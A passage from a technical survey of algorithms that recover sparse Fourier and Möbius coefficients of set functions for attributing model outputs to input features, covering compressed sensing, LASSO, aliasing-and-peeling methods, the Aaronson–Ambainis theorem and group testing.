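Scaling the outputs can increase the number of queries needed, N. The error ε applies to outputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, whereas R² compares the error with the variance of f. If f varies little relative to its largest possible value, dividing by that value leaves a small variance. With a variance of 0.2, an error of 0.1 corresponds to an R² of 0.5. Halving ε to compensate multiplies N by 2^(d+1).

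The computation is still long because the learner calculates an estimate for every set of at most d features before discarding most of them. For three-way interactions among 1,000 features, that means 166 million averages. Standard LASSO and compressed sensing also go through every candidate set. A general, noise-tolerant shortcut for random examples seems unlikely because it would also solve noisy sparse parity, which is believed to be hard.

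With chosen queries, the group search finds the coefficients above a threshold θ without listing every set, and the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality bounds the energy of those below it. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to n, compared with log n for random examples, but the computing time no longer grows like n^d. Methods based on hashing and peeling are designed to keep both the number of queries and the computing time small by assuming that few coefficients matter.

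### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured a related result, that every bounded, low-order function with substantial variance has at least one feature that has a substantial effect on its output. Turturean proved the conjecture in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (November 2026), using a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

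The influence of feature i measures how much the output changes when a random mask has that feature toggled. It is the average of the squared half-change, which equals the energy of all the coefficients that involve the feature:

Inf(i) = average of ((f(S) − f(S with i toggled)) / 2)² = Σ F(T)², over all T that contain i

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), an announcement by the company PSI, gives the four-feature example f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Feature 4 has an influence of 0.0625, features 1 and 2 have 0.005 each, and feature 3 has 0.0025. The variance of f is 0.0725, so someone who knows the formula and reads only the fourth bit of a mask can account for 86% of the variance.

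Turturean proved that every function of order at most d with outputs between −1 and 1 has a feature with

Inf(i) ≥ c · Var(f)^(5/2) / d⁶

where c is about 8 × 10^(−5). The bound does not depend on n. Earlier bounds for general functions shrank exponentially with d. Some dependence on d is unavoidable: a majority vote of n features has a variance of 1, but each feature's influence is at most 1/√n. The vote is not a counterexample because its order is high.

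The proof assigns a weight to every feature at every mask, so that changing any group of features moves the output by no more than the group's total weight. Agarwal and Ben-David had shown that for a bounded function of order d, a total weight of O(d²) is enough, however many features there are. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is the only step that uses the order. Turturean then turns f into a yes-or-no function by asking whether it exceeds a level t, and proves that such a function has an influential feature if the weights are usually small. The weights become large at masks where f is close to t, but the inequality averages their reciprocals, so those masks contribute little to the average. Combining the results for all levels gives the bound for f.

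The motivation came from quantum computing, where a "query" usually means reading part of an unknown input, and f is already known. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of accepting is a function f of order at most 2T in the input's bits. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes how an ordinary computer can predict this probability by reading the most influential bit, putting its value into f, and repeating until f is nearly constant. Turturean calculates that (4T)⁸·ε^(−14)·δ^(−8) reads are enough to predict the probability within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs.

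In attribution, the analyst chooses the mask and so knows every bit of it, but does not know f, and each value of f requires a run of the model. The theorem limits only the number of mask bits read, so it puts no limit on model queries. It also doesn't identify the influential feature. To find it, the analyst has to estimate influences by querying pairs of masks that differ in one feature.

*A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) constructs a decision tree whose depth is on the order of d⁶/v⁵ for a function f of degree d with outputs from 0 to 1 and variance v. On all but a fraction v/16 of masks, the tree correctly predicts whether f is above or below its average whenever f differs from that average by at least v/4. A method that repeatedly splits on the most influential feature will thus always have a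 useful split available while much variance remains.

For inputs of realistic size, a simpler argument gives a stronger guarantee than Turturean's bound. The features' influences add up to at least the variance, so the largest is at least Var(f)/n. With a variance of 0.5 and 1,000 features, that is 0.0005, while Turturean's bound for d = 3 is about 2 × 10^(−8). Turturean's bound is stronger only with more than 26 million features. Turturean doesn't know the best exponents, and the true minimum for the largest influence may be much higher.

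Other theorems limit how many features matter in total. Blanc and colleagues cite a result by Dinur, Friedgut, Kindler and O'Donnell that every bounded function of order d is within ε of a junta, a function that depends on only a limited number of features, here 2^(O(d))/ε². This number grows exponentially with d but does not depend on n. Bhattacharya (2025), in *Random Restrictions of Bounded Low Degree Polynomials Are Juntas*, shows that it falls to a power of d when most features are fixed at random values and only a fraction of about log(d)/d remains free. In a masking experiment, this corresponds to randomly keeping or removing most words, holding those choices fixed, and studying how the output depends on the rest.

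## Sparse regression over a full list of candidate interactions

The low-degree algorithm estimates each coefficient separately, while regression fits them together so that each estimate accounts for the others. An analyst who expects interactions of at most three features can list every set of up to three, give each set an unknown coefficient, and look for a few nonzero coefficients that reproduce the measured outputs. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that took shape around 2005, explains why this can work with far fewer queries than unknown coefficients.

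### More unknowns than equations

Suppose the list has N candidate sets and the analyst has run m masks. Each query gives one linear equation, because the output is a sum of the N unknown coefficients with known signs. Together the equations read

y = A·F + e

Here y holds the m outputs, F holds the N coefficients, and e is the part of y that the listed terms cannot explain. The matrix A has a row for each mask and a column for each candidate set, and each entry is the parity (+1 or −1) of that set at that mask. With all 2^n masks and all 2^n sets, A would be the Hadamard matrix. Using random masks means keeping random rows of that matrix.

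If m is smaller than N, infinitely many choices of F fit the outputs. The natural choice is the one with the fewest nonzero coefficients, but finding it requires trying an enormous number of combinations of coefficients. Compressed sensing instead picks the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, which a linear program can find efficiently.

A case with two words and three masks shows why this works. The masks keep neither word, only the first, or only the second. Suppose the only nonzero coefficient is 0.8, on the pair, so the outputs are 0.8, −0.8 and −0.8. Every solution of the three equations has the form

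F(∅) = t, F({1}) = −t, F({2}) = −t, F({1,2}) = 0.8 + t

The absolute values add up to 3|t| + |0.8 + t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so minimizing the sum gives the correct answer from three queries instead of four.

These three masks are not enough to recover every function with two nonzero coefficients. For example, a function with F({2}) = 1 and F({1,2}) = −1 and a function with F(∅) = 1 and F({1}) = −1 both give the outputs 0, 2 and 0, so no method can tell them apart without the fourth query.

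Real outputs never fit a short sum exactly, so analysts usually use LASSO, which balances the fit against the size of the coefficients by minimising

(1/2m) Σ (f(S) − f̂(S))² + λ Σ |F(T)|

Most solvers update one coefficient at a time. For a set T, the solver subtracts the other terms from the outputs, multiplies what is left by the parity of T, and averages over the masks to get a number z. If |z| is at most λ, the coefficient becomes zero. Otherwise it becomes z, moved towards zero by λ. The solver cycles through the list until the coefficients converge. Analysts often choose λ by cross-validation, fitting on some of the masks and checking the predictions on the rest.

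### The restricted isometry property

Over all 2^n masks, the average of f² equals the sum of the squared coefficients. A set of m masks has the restricted isometry property of order k, with constant ε, if this stays nearly true on those masks for every function with at most k nonzero coefficients:

(1 − ε) Σ F(T)² ≤ (1/m) Σ f(S)² ≤ (1 + ε) Σ F(T)²

The middle sum runs over the m masks. If two different functions each have s nonzero coefficients, their difference has at most 2s. If the property holds for k = 2s, that difference cannot be zero on every mask, so the outputs distinguish the two functions. *The Restricted Isometry Property of Subsampled Fourier Matrices* (Haviv and Regev, 2015) cites the standard result that an ε below √2 − 1, about 0.41, also lets the linear program find the right function.

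The guarantee is weaker for functions that are only roughly sparse. The error in F, measured as the square root of its energy, is at most a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the left-out coefficients, divided by √s. Suppose s = 100 and there are 10,000 further coefficients of size 0.001. Their energy is only 0.01, but their absolute values add up to 10, so the bound allows an error with an energy of about 1, which could be as much as the energy of the whole function. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual error may be much smaller.

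Haviv and Regev proved that about k·log²k·log N random rows of the Hadamard matrix have the property with high probability. The earliest bound, by Candès and Tao, was k·log⁶N. *Polynomial approximation via compressed sensing of high-dimensional functions on lower sets* (2016) gives an estimate for general bounded orthonormal systems, which include a list restricted to low-order parities. The masks have to be random because nobody knows how to construct a similarly small set that is certain to work (*Approximation of Functions*, 2026).

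*Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* (Stobbe and Krause, 2012) applied this theory to functions on sets. One application was reconstructing a graph from the values of random cuts. A cut splits the vertices into two groups, and its value is the total weight of the edges between them. An edge of weight w contributes −w/2 to the Fourier coefficient of its two endpoints and w/2 to the constant, so the cut function of a graph with 500 edges has 501 nonzero coefficients. Stobbe and Krause proved that about s·log⁴N random queries are enough. They also used the method to build fast surrogates for set functions that are slow to evaluate.

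In the same year, *Learning Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (Negahban and Shah, 2012) gave a simpler proof that doesn't use the restricted isometry property. Because parities are orthogonal, the product of two different ones averages close to zero over m random masks. With high probability, this average is at most 4√(n/m) in absolute value for all pairs at once. With 4,096·s²·n masks, the bound is 1/(16s), which is small enough that no combination of s parities can closely approximate another on those masks. If the analyst can narrow the possibilities to N candidates, log N replaces n.

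The formulas give very different numbers for third-order interactions among 100 features, where N = 166,751. The table uses s = 100 and natural logarithms, and sets every unknown or unoptimised constant to 1.

| Result | Formula | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Candès and Tao | s·log⁶N | 302 million |
| Stobbe and Krause | s·log⁴N | 2.1 million |
| Negahban and Shah | s²·log N | 120,000 |
| Haviv and Regev | s·log²s·log N | 25,500 |

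The first two exceed N, and N well-chosen masks would be enough to find every coefficient with ordinary linear algebra. Negahban and Shah's bound grows faster with s than Stobbe and Krause's but is far smaller at this size.

For the full Hadamard matrix, the number of rows can be improved by at most about one factor of log k. *An Improved Lower Bound for Sparse Reconstruction from Subsampled Hadamard Matrices* (Błasiok, Lopatto and colleagues, 2019) proves that recovering every k-sparse function takes at least on the order of k·log k·log(N/k) random rows. The proof uses functions whose k equal coefficients cancel on all but a 1/k fraction of the masks. If the sample misses that fraction, every sampled output is zero, and the function can't be distinguished from the zero function.

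ANDs have the same problem. With 100 features and 500 random masks, about ten of the 75 million sets of five features never appear together in a mask, so no method could detect an AND over any of those sets. *Improved Lower Bounds for the Restricted Isometry Property of Subsampled Fourier Matrices* (Rao, 2019) independently reached a similar bound by comparing the task to collecting coupons, where the last few missing coupons take the longest to find.

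Both theorems apply only to large k. In Błasiok and colleagues' detailed statement, k must be at least n¹², or 10³⁶ for 1,000 features, and in Rao's main theorem it must be at least on the order of n². Both theorems also concern masks that work for every sparse function at once. An analyst who draws new masks for each prompt needs them to work for only one function, which may take fewer masks.

### The cost of the list

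If the list contains every set of at most d features, its length N grows like n^d. Log N is then roughly d·log n, so the number of queries grows roughly like s·d·log n. The table again uses s = 100 and ignores constants and the extra factors of log s.

| Features | Highest order | Candidate sets | s·d·log₂ n | Size of A at one byte per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5,051 | 1,329 | 7 MB |
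| 100 | 3 | 166,751 | 1,993 | 330 MB |
| 100 | 5 | 79 million | 3,322 | 260 GB |
| 1,000 | 2 | 500,501 | 1,993 | 1 GB |
| 1,000 | 3 | 167 million | 2,990 | 500 GB |
| 1,000 | 5 | 8.3 trillion | 4,983 | 41,000 TB |

From the first row to the last, the list becomes 1.6 billion times longer, while the number of queries rises less than fourfold. A solver can compute columns as needed instead of storing them, but it still has to compare each one with the outputs. LASSO usually needs many passes through the list. With 1,000 features, at ten billion operations per second, one pass takes 50 seconds for order three and 48 days for order five.

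Amrollahi, Zandieh and colleagues (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions*, developed a hashing method that does not need a full list of candidate interactions. They report that it reconstructs sparse graphs with about 800 vertices in two seconds, whereas earlier methods handled only about 100 vertices in a similar time.

For short inputs, the list is manageable. In an appendix to *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues recommend running LASSO directly on the parities when n is not too large and the interactions are of low order. Their printed formula omits the parities' signs, which the regression needs. Their code includes approximate message passing, a solver that can be much faster than updating one coefficient at a time. They suggest that a more refined version of SPEX would choose between direct LASSO and the full algorithm based on n and d.

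The savings in queries can also disappear for short inputs. For 100 features and order two, the formula gives 1,329 queries, compared with 5,051 for testing every pair directly, but a constant factor of four would eliminate the savings.

### Why the guarantee fails for ANDs

The same regression can use ANDs as its columns, but their overlap breaks the restricted isometry property. Suppose two columns, scaled to length 1, have an overlap of μ. Their difference has squared length 2 − 2μ, whereas orthogonal columns would give 2. The constant ε must therefore be at least μ, and the overlap of 0.71 between nested ANDs is well above the limit of 0.41. Running more masks doesn't help, because it only brings the measured overlap closer to 0.71.

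Masks that keep fewer features reduce the overlap but rarely separate large ANDs. Erginbas and colleagues calculate that if the overlap is capped at 0.4, each additional feature in the AND multiplies the number of masks needed by about six.

Regression on ANDs can still work without this guarantee. An analyst can also fit parities and convert the result. Kang and colleagues found that LASSO on parities usually gave more faithful surrogates than Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, two interaction indices they computed by regression on ANDs.

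### Single-feature surrogates

With d = 1, the list has only n + 1 columns, and the regression is the usual baseline for long inputs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses it to find which sentences in a prompt led a language model to give a particular response. It repeatedly deletes a random set of sentences, half of them on average, and records the probability p of the original response each time. It then fits log(p/(1−p)) by LASSO. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

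Using log(p/(1−p)) instead of p affects whether an interaction appears. Suppose a response has a probability of 1% without either of two sentences, and each sentence multiplies its odds by 30. The probability is then 23% with one sentence and 90% with both. Together, the sentences raise the probability by 45 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects, but on the log-odds scale the two effects add up, so there is no interaction.

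*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same method to individual tokens. For training data, *Datamodels* (2022) uses LASSO to predict how strongly a trained model favours the correct answer on a given example, based on which training examples the model saw. Even with only single-feature terms, most available solvers were too slow or needed too much memory. A list of pairs for 50,000 training examples would have 1.25 billion entries. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) also uses LASSO, so that it can train fewer models than there are training examples.

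Apart from LASSO's shrinkage, each weight in ContextCite estimates the average change in output from adding that sentence, which equals −2·F({i}). Different interactions can produce the same weights. Suppose the output is 1 if the prompt contains both of two sentences and 0 otherwise. Each sentence gets a weight of 0.5. If either sentence alone is enough to make the output 1, each again gets 0.5, and R² is 2/3 in both cases. The surrogate predicts that removing one of the two sentences from the full prompt lowers the output by 0.5 in both cases, but the actual drop is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

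### Shortening the list before the regression

*Sparse Polynomial Learning and Graph Sketching* (2014) describes how to find a short list that is certain to contain the right sets, provided that the function's largest output always comes from the same combination of signs of its s parities. The algorithm collects random masks that produce this largest output. Each relevant parity has the same sign on all of these masks, so the algorithm can rule out any set whose parity changes sign. This leaves at most 2^(s+1) candidates for the regression, which is 2,048 sets for s = 10 but about 10³⁰ for s = 100. The largest output may also occur on only one mask in 2^s, so the method suits functions with very few terms.

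Recent work on shortening the list is scarce. *Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling* (2025) fits the effects of single features first and then selects interactions. It focuses on confidence intervals for the selected interactions, since naive intervals ignore that the interactions were chosen using the same data. In one test, it analyzed 735 records, about a tenth of a dataset, and checked the discoveries against the rest.

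A simpler shortcut is to list only interactions among the features with the largest single effects. Keeping 50 of 1,000 words reduces the third-order list from 167 million sets to 20,876. But a word can matter mainly through its interactions. In the two-word film review example, "fails" has a coefficient of only −0.1, while the pair "never" and "fails" has a coefficient of 0.7. A cutoff of 0.2 on the size of single-word coefficients would remove "fails" and therefore the pair, which has the largest coefficient in the function.

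## Sparse Fourier recovery by aliasing and peeling

Signal-processing researchers found a way to identify the important feature sets in a Fourier expansion from the outputs, without a list of candidate sets. The analyst runs masks in structured batches, so that the 2^n coefficients add up into a small number of known groups, called bins. If only a few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them, and a few more batches show which set it belongs to. The analyst then subtracts that coefficient from every other bin it falls into, which leaves more of the large coefficients alone in their bins.

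The algebra is easier if we write a set of features as a string k of n bits, with a 1 for each feature in the set. With four features, F(1101) is the coefficient of {1, 2, 4}. For a mask m, ⟨m,k⟩ is the number of features in k that m keeps, so the parity is (−1)^⟨m,k⟩. We add strings bit by bit modulo 2, so m + p is m with every feature in p toggled.

### The aliasing and shift identities

The analyst evaluates only 2^b of the 2^n masks (for example, with b = 7), chosen using a b × n binary matrix M. Each column of M is a b-bit label for one feature. For each b-bit string ℓ, the mask Mᵀℓ keeps a feature if its label and ℓ both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. Features with the same label are therefore always kept or removed together.

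A small Fourier transform of the 2^b outputs gives one number for each b-bit string j:

U(j) = 2^(−b) Σ (−1)^⟨j,ℓ⟩ f(Mᵀℓ), over all ℓ

The aliasing identity relates these numbers to the coefficients of f:

U(j) = Σ F(k), over all k with Mk = j

Here Mk, also called the hash of k, is the sum of the labels of the features in k. The identity follows from writing f as a sum of parities. The counts ⟨Mᵀℓ,k⟩ and ⟨ℓ,Mk⟩ are either both odd or both even, so the coefficient of F(k) in U(j) is the average of (−1)^⟨ℓ,Mk+j⟩ over all ℓ. If Mk = j, every term is 1, so the average is 1. Otherwise, Mk + j contains at least one 1, so exactly half of the strings ℓ overlap it in an odd number of places and the average is zero.

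The analyst then repeats the batch with the features in a fixed set p toggled in every mask. Toggling multiplies the parity of k by (−1)^⟨p,k⟩, which gives the shift identity:

U_p(j) = Σ (−1)^⟨p,k⟩ F(k), over all k with Mk = j

Each bin holds the same coefficients as before, but some have changed sign. If p is the single feature i, a coefficient changes sign exactly when its set contains i.

### Recognising a bin with one coefficient

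*A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (Scheibler, Haghighatshoar and Vetterli, 2013) builds a recovery algorithm on these two identities. Suppose a bin is a singleton, meaning it holds only one nonzero coefficient F(k). Its reading is F(k) in the unshifted batch, and after toggling feature i it is −F(k) if k contains i and F(k) if it doesn't. The ratio of the two readings is therefore −1 or 1, so one shift per feature determines k. The bin's number already gives b equations about k, so only n − b shifts are needed. If any ratio is not 1 or −1, the bin holds several coefficients.

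The sum of two nonzero coefficients, a and b, can't be mistaken for a single coefficient. Their sets differ in at least one feature, and toggling that feature changes the sum from a + b to a − b or b − a, which has a different magnitude. A sum of three or more can be mistaken for one coefficient if its magnitude happens to stay the same whichever feature is toggled. Scheibler and colleagues prove that this has probability zero if the coefficients' values come from a continuous distribution.

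ANDs violate that condition because their coefficients all have the same size. Suppose f is the AND of features 1 and 2, and the unshifted batch always removes both. The four coefficients (1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4) then fall into the same bin. The bin looks empty because its reading is zero both without a shift and after toggling either feature alone, since none of these masks keeps both features. A shift by a random set of features restores both one time in four, and would then expose the mistake.

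### A worked example with four features

Let the nonzero coefficients be F(1101) = 3, F(1110) = −2 and F(0101) = 1. Hash A groups them by bits 1–2, and hash B by bits 3–4. The unshifted batch for hash A varies features 1 and 2 and removes the others. Its outputs are f(0000) = 2, f(1000) = 0, f(0100) = −2 and f(1100) = 0. For bin 11, the small transform gives (2 − 0 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1. By the aliasing identity, this should equal F(1101) + F(1110), which is 3 − 2 = 1.

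The table lists every bin that isn't zero throughout. The analyst sees the readings but not the second column.

| Hash and bin | Coefficients inside | No shift | Toggle 1 | Toggle 2 | Toggle 3 | Toggle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 01 | 0101 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| A, 11 | 1101 and 1110 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 5 | −5 |
| B, 01 | 1101 and 0101 | 4 | −2 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| B, 10 | 1110 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

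Without a shift, the value in both bins of hash A is 1. In bin 01, the ratios are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the bin holds a single coefficient of 1 at 0101. In bin 11, the readings of 5 and −5 show a collision. In hash B, bin 10 is a singleton with a coefficient of −2 at 1110, and the −2 in bin 01 shows another collision.

Coefficient 1101 shares its bin with another coefficient in both hashes, so the analyst can't read it yet. But the analyst now knows 0101, the other coefficient in bin 01 of hash B. Subtracting its contributions (1, 1, −1, 1, −1) from that bin, a step called peeling, leaves 3, −3, −3, 3 and −3. The ratios are now −1, −1, 1 and −1, so the remaining coefficient is at 1101 and has value 3. Peeling 1110 from bin 11 of hash A leaves the same five numbers, which confirms the result. After the analyst has peeled all three coefficients, every bin is zero.

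The example shows the mechanism but saves almost no queries. Its two hashes each use five batches of four masks, for a total of 40 outputs, and these come from 15 of the 16 possible masks. The savings appear at larger n. With 100 features and 100 nonzero coefficients, three hashes of 64 bins need 3 × 64 × 95 = 18,240 queries, compared with about 10^30 possible masks. The analyst can choose all the queries in advance and run them in parallel, since peeling requires no new ones.

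### Why peeling finishes or stalls

Peeling stalls when every bin that isn't empty holds at least two coefficients. Li, Bradley and colleagues (2015), in *SPRIGHT*, calculate how many bins are enough to avoid this. Suppose there are s coefficients and C hashes with B bins each, and every coefficient lands in a random bin of each hash. Pick a coefficient and one of its bins. The analyst can peel it from that bin once it is alone in at least one of its other C − 1 bins. If p_i is the chance that it is still there after i rounds, then p_0 = 1 and

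p_i = (1 − e^(−(s/B)·p_(i−1)))^(C−1)

The exponential is the chance that a given one of the coefficient's other bins no longer holds any other coefficient. With three hashes and an average of two coefficients per bin, p falls to 0.75, 0.60, 0.49, 0.39, 0.29, 0.20, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.005, and then almost to zero. With three coefficients per bin, it falls to 0.90, 0.87 and 0.86, and then settles at 0.85, so about 78% of the coefficients are never recovered. The two cases differ less before peeling begins, when 35% of coefficients are alone in at least one bin at two per bin, and 14% at three per bin.

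Li and colleagues compute the smallest number of bins for which p goes to zero:

| Hashes | Bins per coefficient in each hash | Bins per coefficient in total | Most coefficients per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0000 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.4073 | 1.22 | 2.46 |
| 4 | 0.3237 | 1.29 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 0.2850 | 1.43 | 3.51 |
| 6 | 0.2616 | 1.57 | 3.82 |

Three hashes need the fewest bins. Scheibler and colleagues ran simulations using four hashes with 131,072 bins each, and the results agreed with the theory. The success rate dropped sharply to zero above about three coefficients per bin.

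The recursion does not account for small groups of coefficients that block each other. In the simplest case, two coefficients share a bin in every hash, so peeling can never separate them. The expected number of such pairs is about s²/(2B^C). For 100 coefficients and 64 bins per hash, that is 1.2 pairs with two hashes but only 0.02 with three. If the number of bins grows in proportion to s, the expected number of pairs stays constant with two hashes and falls in proportion to 1/s with three. The proofs therefore require at least three hashes, and Li and colleagues show that the chance of failure is then on the order of 1/s.

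### Recovery with noise

Ratios are never exactly 1 or −1 when the outputs contain errors. Scheibler and colleagues call their algorithm "absolutely not robust to noise", and even rounding errors caused problems on very large inputs. A wrong identification also causes errors in other bins, because the analyst subtracts a coefficient that doesn't exist from one bin in every hash.

Li and colleagues replaced the exact ratio test with three steps. The algorithm first averages a bin's squared readings over many random shifts, and counts the bin as empty if the average is no larger than noise would produce. Otherwise, it finds the single coefficient that best fits the readings. It then subtracts this coefficient and checks that only noise remains. If more remains, it treats the bin as a collision and returns to it after further peeling. Each reading averages many outputs, so if the outputs have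 independent errors of standard deviation σ, the reading's error has a standard deviation of only σ/2^(b/2).

The middle step has two designs. The first uses majority votes, much like the test for a noisy parity. It compares the sign of the reading under a random set p with the sign after also toggling feature i, and a vote over many random p decides whether i belongs to k. This takes on the order of s·n² queries. The second treats the n bits of k as a message and chooses the shifts so that the signs of the readings encode it. A decoder then corrects the wrong signs. This takes only on the order of s·n queries.

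The sample counts have large constant factors. In the experiments, the voting design used about 6·s·n² samples and the coded design about 12·s·n. For n = 14 and ten coefficients, rounding up to 16 bins gives 18,816 samples for the voting design, more than the 16,384 possible masks. For n = 100 and 100 coefficients, with 128 bins, the voting design would need about 7.7 million samples and the coded design 153,600.

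The coded design also assumes that repeated queries have independent errors. It runs the unshifted batch about n times and determines the coefficient's sign by vote. With a deterministic model, these repetitions don't help, because the noise is mostly small coefficients that share the bin, and they are the same each time. New shifts do help, because they change the signs of the small coefficients so that they partly cancel, unless there are enough small coefficients to hide the large ones in every bin.

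### More than two states per position

Proteins don't fit the scheme of keeping or removing parts, because each position holds one of 20 amino acids and an experimenter replaces one with another. Giving each position 20 yes-or-no features makes the input 20 times longer. It also makes most masks meaningless, since exactly one of the 20 features must be present at each position, and the structured batches would include many of these masks.

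Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Computing Sparse Fourier Transforms of q-ary Functions*, extend the method to positions with q possible values, numbered 0 to q − 1. All arithmetic on strings is now modulo q, and the complex number ω = e^(2πi/q) takes the place of −1:

U_p(j) = Σ ω^⟨p,k⟩ F(k), over all k with Mk = j

The ratio of two readings from a singleton now has size 1 and an angle that is a multiple of 360°/q. The angle gives one symbol of k. For q = 2, the angles are 0° and 180°, which correspond to the signs used above. For the four bases of RNA, the angles are 90° apart, but for 20 amino acids they are only 18° apart, so a small error can cause a misreading. Under the paper's bound on misreadings, going from q = 2 to q = 20 requires a signal 81 times stronger relative to the noise.

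Proteins motivated the method, but the tests use synthetic functions and RNA. On synthetic functions with q = 3 and 100 coefficients, the method took under 0.1 seconds for 18 positions, while LASSO's running time grew exponentially with the number of positions. For RNA sequences of 18 bases, the task was to learn the folding energy that ViennaRNA computes. Querying about 7 million of the 69 billion sequences (0.01%) brought the error below 10% of the average squared energy. This measure doesn't subtract the mean energy before squaring, and folding energies are almost never positive, so predicting a constant would already remove part of the error.

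The number of plausible values can also differ between positions. *Efficient Algorithm for Sparse Fourier Transform of Generalized q-ary Functions* (Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh, 2025) allows for this. Its algorithm used up to 13 times fewer samples to explain models of protein fitness and heart disease than methods that use the same q at every position.

### Where the coefficients are allowed to lie

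The guarantees of Scheibler and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Erginbas and colleagues assume that the nonzero coefficients lie at uniformly random positions among all possible strings. For 100 removable features, a random string contains about 50 ones, so a typical interaction would involve about 50 features, far more than the two or three an analyst might expect.

The mismatch can make the simplest hashes fail. Suppose each hash reads seven of the 100 bits, as hashes A and B each read two of four. Then 86% of all pairs contain none of those seven features, so they fall into bin 0000000. With three hashes that read different bits, 62% of pairs fall into bin 0000000 under all three, so peeling can't separate them.

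Random labels remove most of the problem. If every entry of M is a random bit, any two different sets share a bin with probability 2^(−b), whatever their order. In the simulations by Scheibler and colleagues, random hashes did at least as well as the fixed ones, and Kang and colleagues use random hashes in *SPEX*. But the collisions are not independent. If {1} and {2} share a bin, then so do {1,3} and {2,3}, and low-order spectra tend to contain such related sets. Erginbas and colleagues report that random hashes work well on low-order functions in practice, but they have not been able to prove it because of this dependence.

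An experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests that the method can work on clustered, low-order spectra. They recovered hypergraphs with 50 to 400 nodes from exact cut values. Each hypergraph had three to nine edges, with at most six nodes per edge. Every nonzero coefficient belongs to a subset of one of these edges, so each hypergraph has at most 280 nonzero coefficients, all of order six or lower.

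Amrollahi and colleagues assume nothing about where the nonzero coefficients are, except that their order is at most d. The algorithm makes the random choices itself, so the guarantee covers every sparse function of that order. The limit on order also reduces the number of queries. Identifying a set of three features among 1,000 takes only about 27 bits of information, so a singleton doesn't need a separate shift for every feature. About d·log n well-chosen shifts are enough. Kang and colleagues similarly reduce the number of shifts by taking them from an error-correcting code.

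A robust version of the algorithm by Amrollahi and colleagues makes no statistical assumptions about the noise either. The energy of its error is at most a constant times the energy of the coefficients left out. For a long tail of small interactions, this guarantee is much better than the one for the linear program in compressed sensing. In the earlier example with 10,000 small leftover coefficients, the bound on the error energy falls from about 1 to a constant times 0.01.

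*Nearly Optimal Deterministic Algorithm for Sparse Walsh-Hadamard Transform* (Cheraghchi and Indyk, 2015) gives an algorithm that uses fixed masks and makes no random choices. Its running time is a power of n times a factor that grows only slightly faster than s. The best earlier deterministic algorithm for the ordinary discrete Fourier transform took time proportional to s².

The table compares the published bounds. The last column gives their values for n = 1,000, s = 100 and d = 3, with base-2 logarithms and constants ignored.

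| Algorithm | Queries | Computing time | Assumed positions | Queries in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheibler and colleagues, exact outputs | s·(n − log s) | s·log s·(n − log s) | random | 99,000 |
| Li and colleagues, noisy, coded shifts | s·n | s·n² | random | 100,000 |
| Li and colleagues, noisy, voting | s·n² | s·n³ | random | 100 million |
| Erginbas and colleagues, exact outputs | s·n | s·n²·log q | random | 100,000 |
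| Erginbas and colleagues, noisy, fixed q | s·n² | s·n³ | random | 100 million |
| Amrollahi and colleagues, exact outputs | s·d·log n | s·n·log²s·log n·log d | any, up to order d | 3,000 |

The figure of 3,000 is about the same as the estimate for sparse regression on all sets of up to three features, but regression also requires searching the full list of sets. The methods with a bound of s·n use about one shift per feature, which is worthwhile only if the important interactions might contain a large share of the features.

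## Sparse Möbius recovery by group testing

In the Fourier basis, toggling a feature reverses the sign of every coefficient that involves it. In the Möbius basis, removing the feature deletes those coefficients from the sum. If the analyst removes a whole pool of features P from the full input, the output becomes

f(all features except P) = Σ I(T), over all T that contain no feature in P

Subtracting this from the output on the full input gives the sum over all sets that contain at least one feature in P.

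Suppose f has only one nonzero coefficient, on an unknown set T. When the analyst removes the features in P, the output becomes zero if T contains any of them and stays unchanged otherwise. Robert Dorfman studied the same kind of yes-or-no question in 1943, when the US Army was screening soldiers for syphilis. Group testing mixes blood from many soldiers, which saves tests because one negative result clears everyone in the pool. Here, the features in T correspond to the infected soldiers.

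If each pool can depend on earlier results, halving works well. When T has at most d features, Frank Hwang's 1972 method divides the n features into d groups, tests each group, and keeps halving any group that tests positive until it isolates a member of T. This takes on the order of d·log(n/d) tests, or about 25 for three features out of 1,000.

If the analyst must choose all the pools in advance, a d-disjunct matrix is enough. Its rows are pools and its columns are features. For any set of d features, every other feature is in at least one pool that contains none of the d. Every feature outside T is therefore in some pool whose removal leaves the output unchanged. The analyst crosses out every feature in such pools, and exactly T remains. These matrices need on the order of d²·log n pools, or about 90 in the same example. Random pools need only about d·log n if the analyst accepts a small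 chance of error.

### The Sparse Möbius Transform

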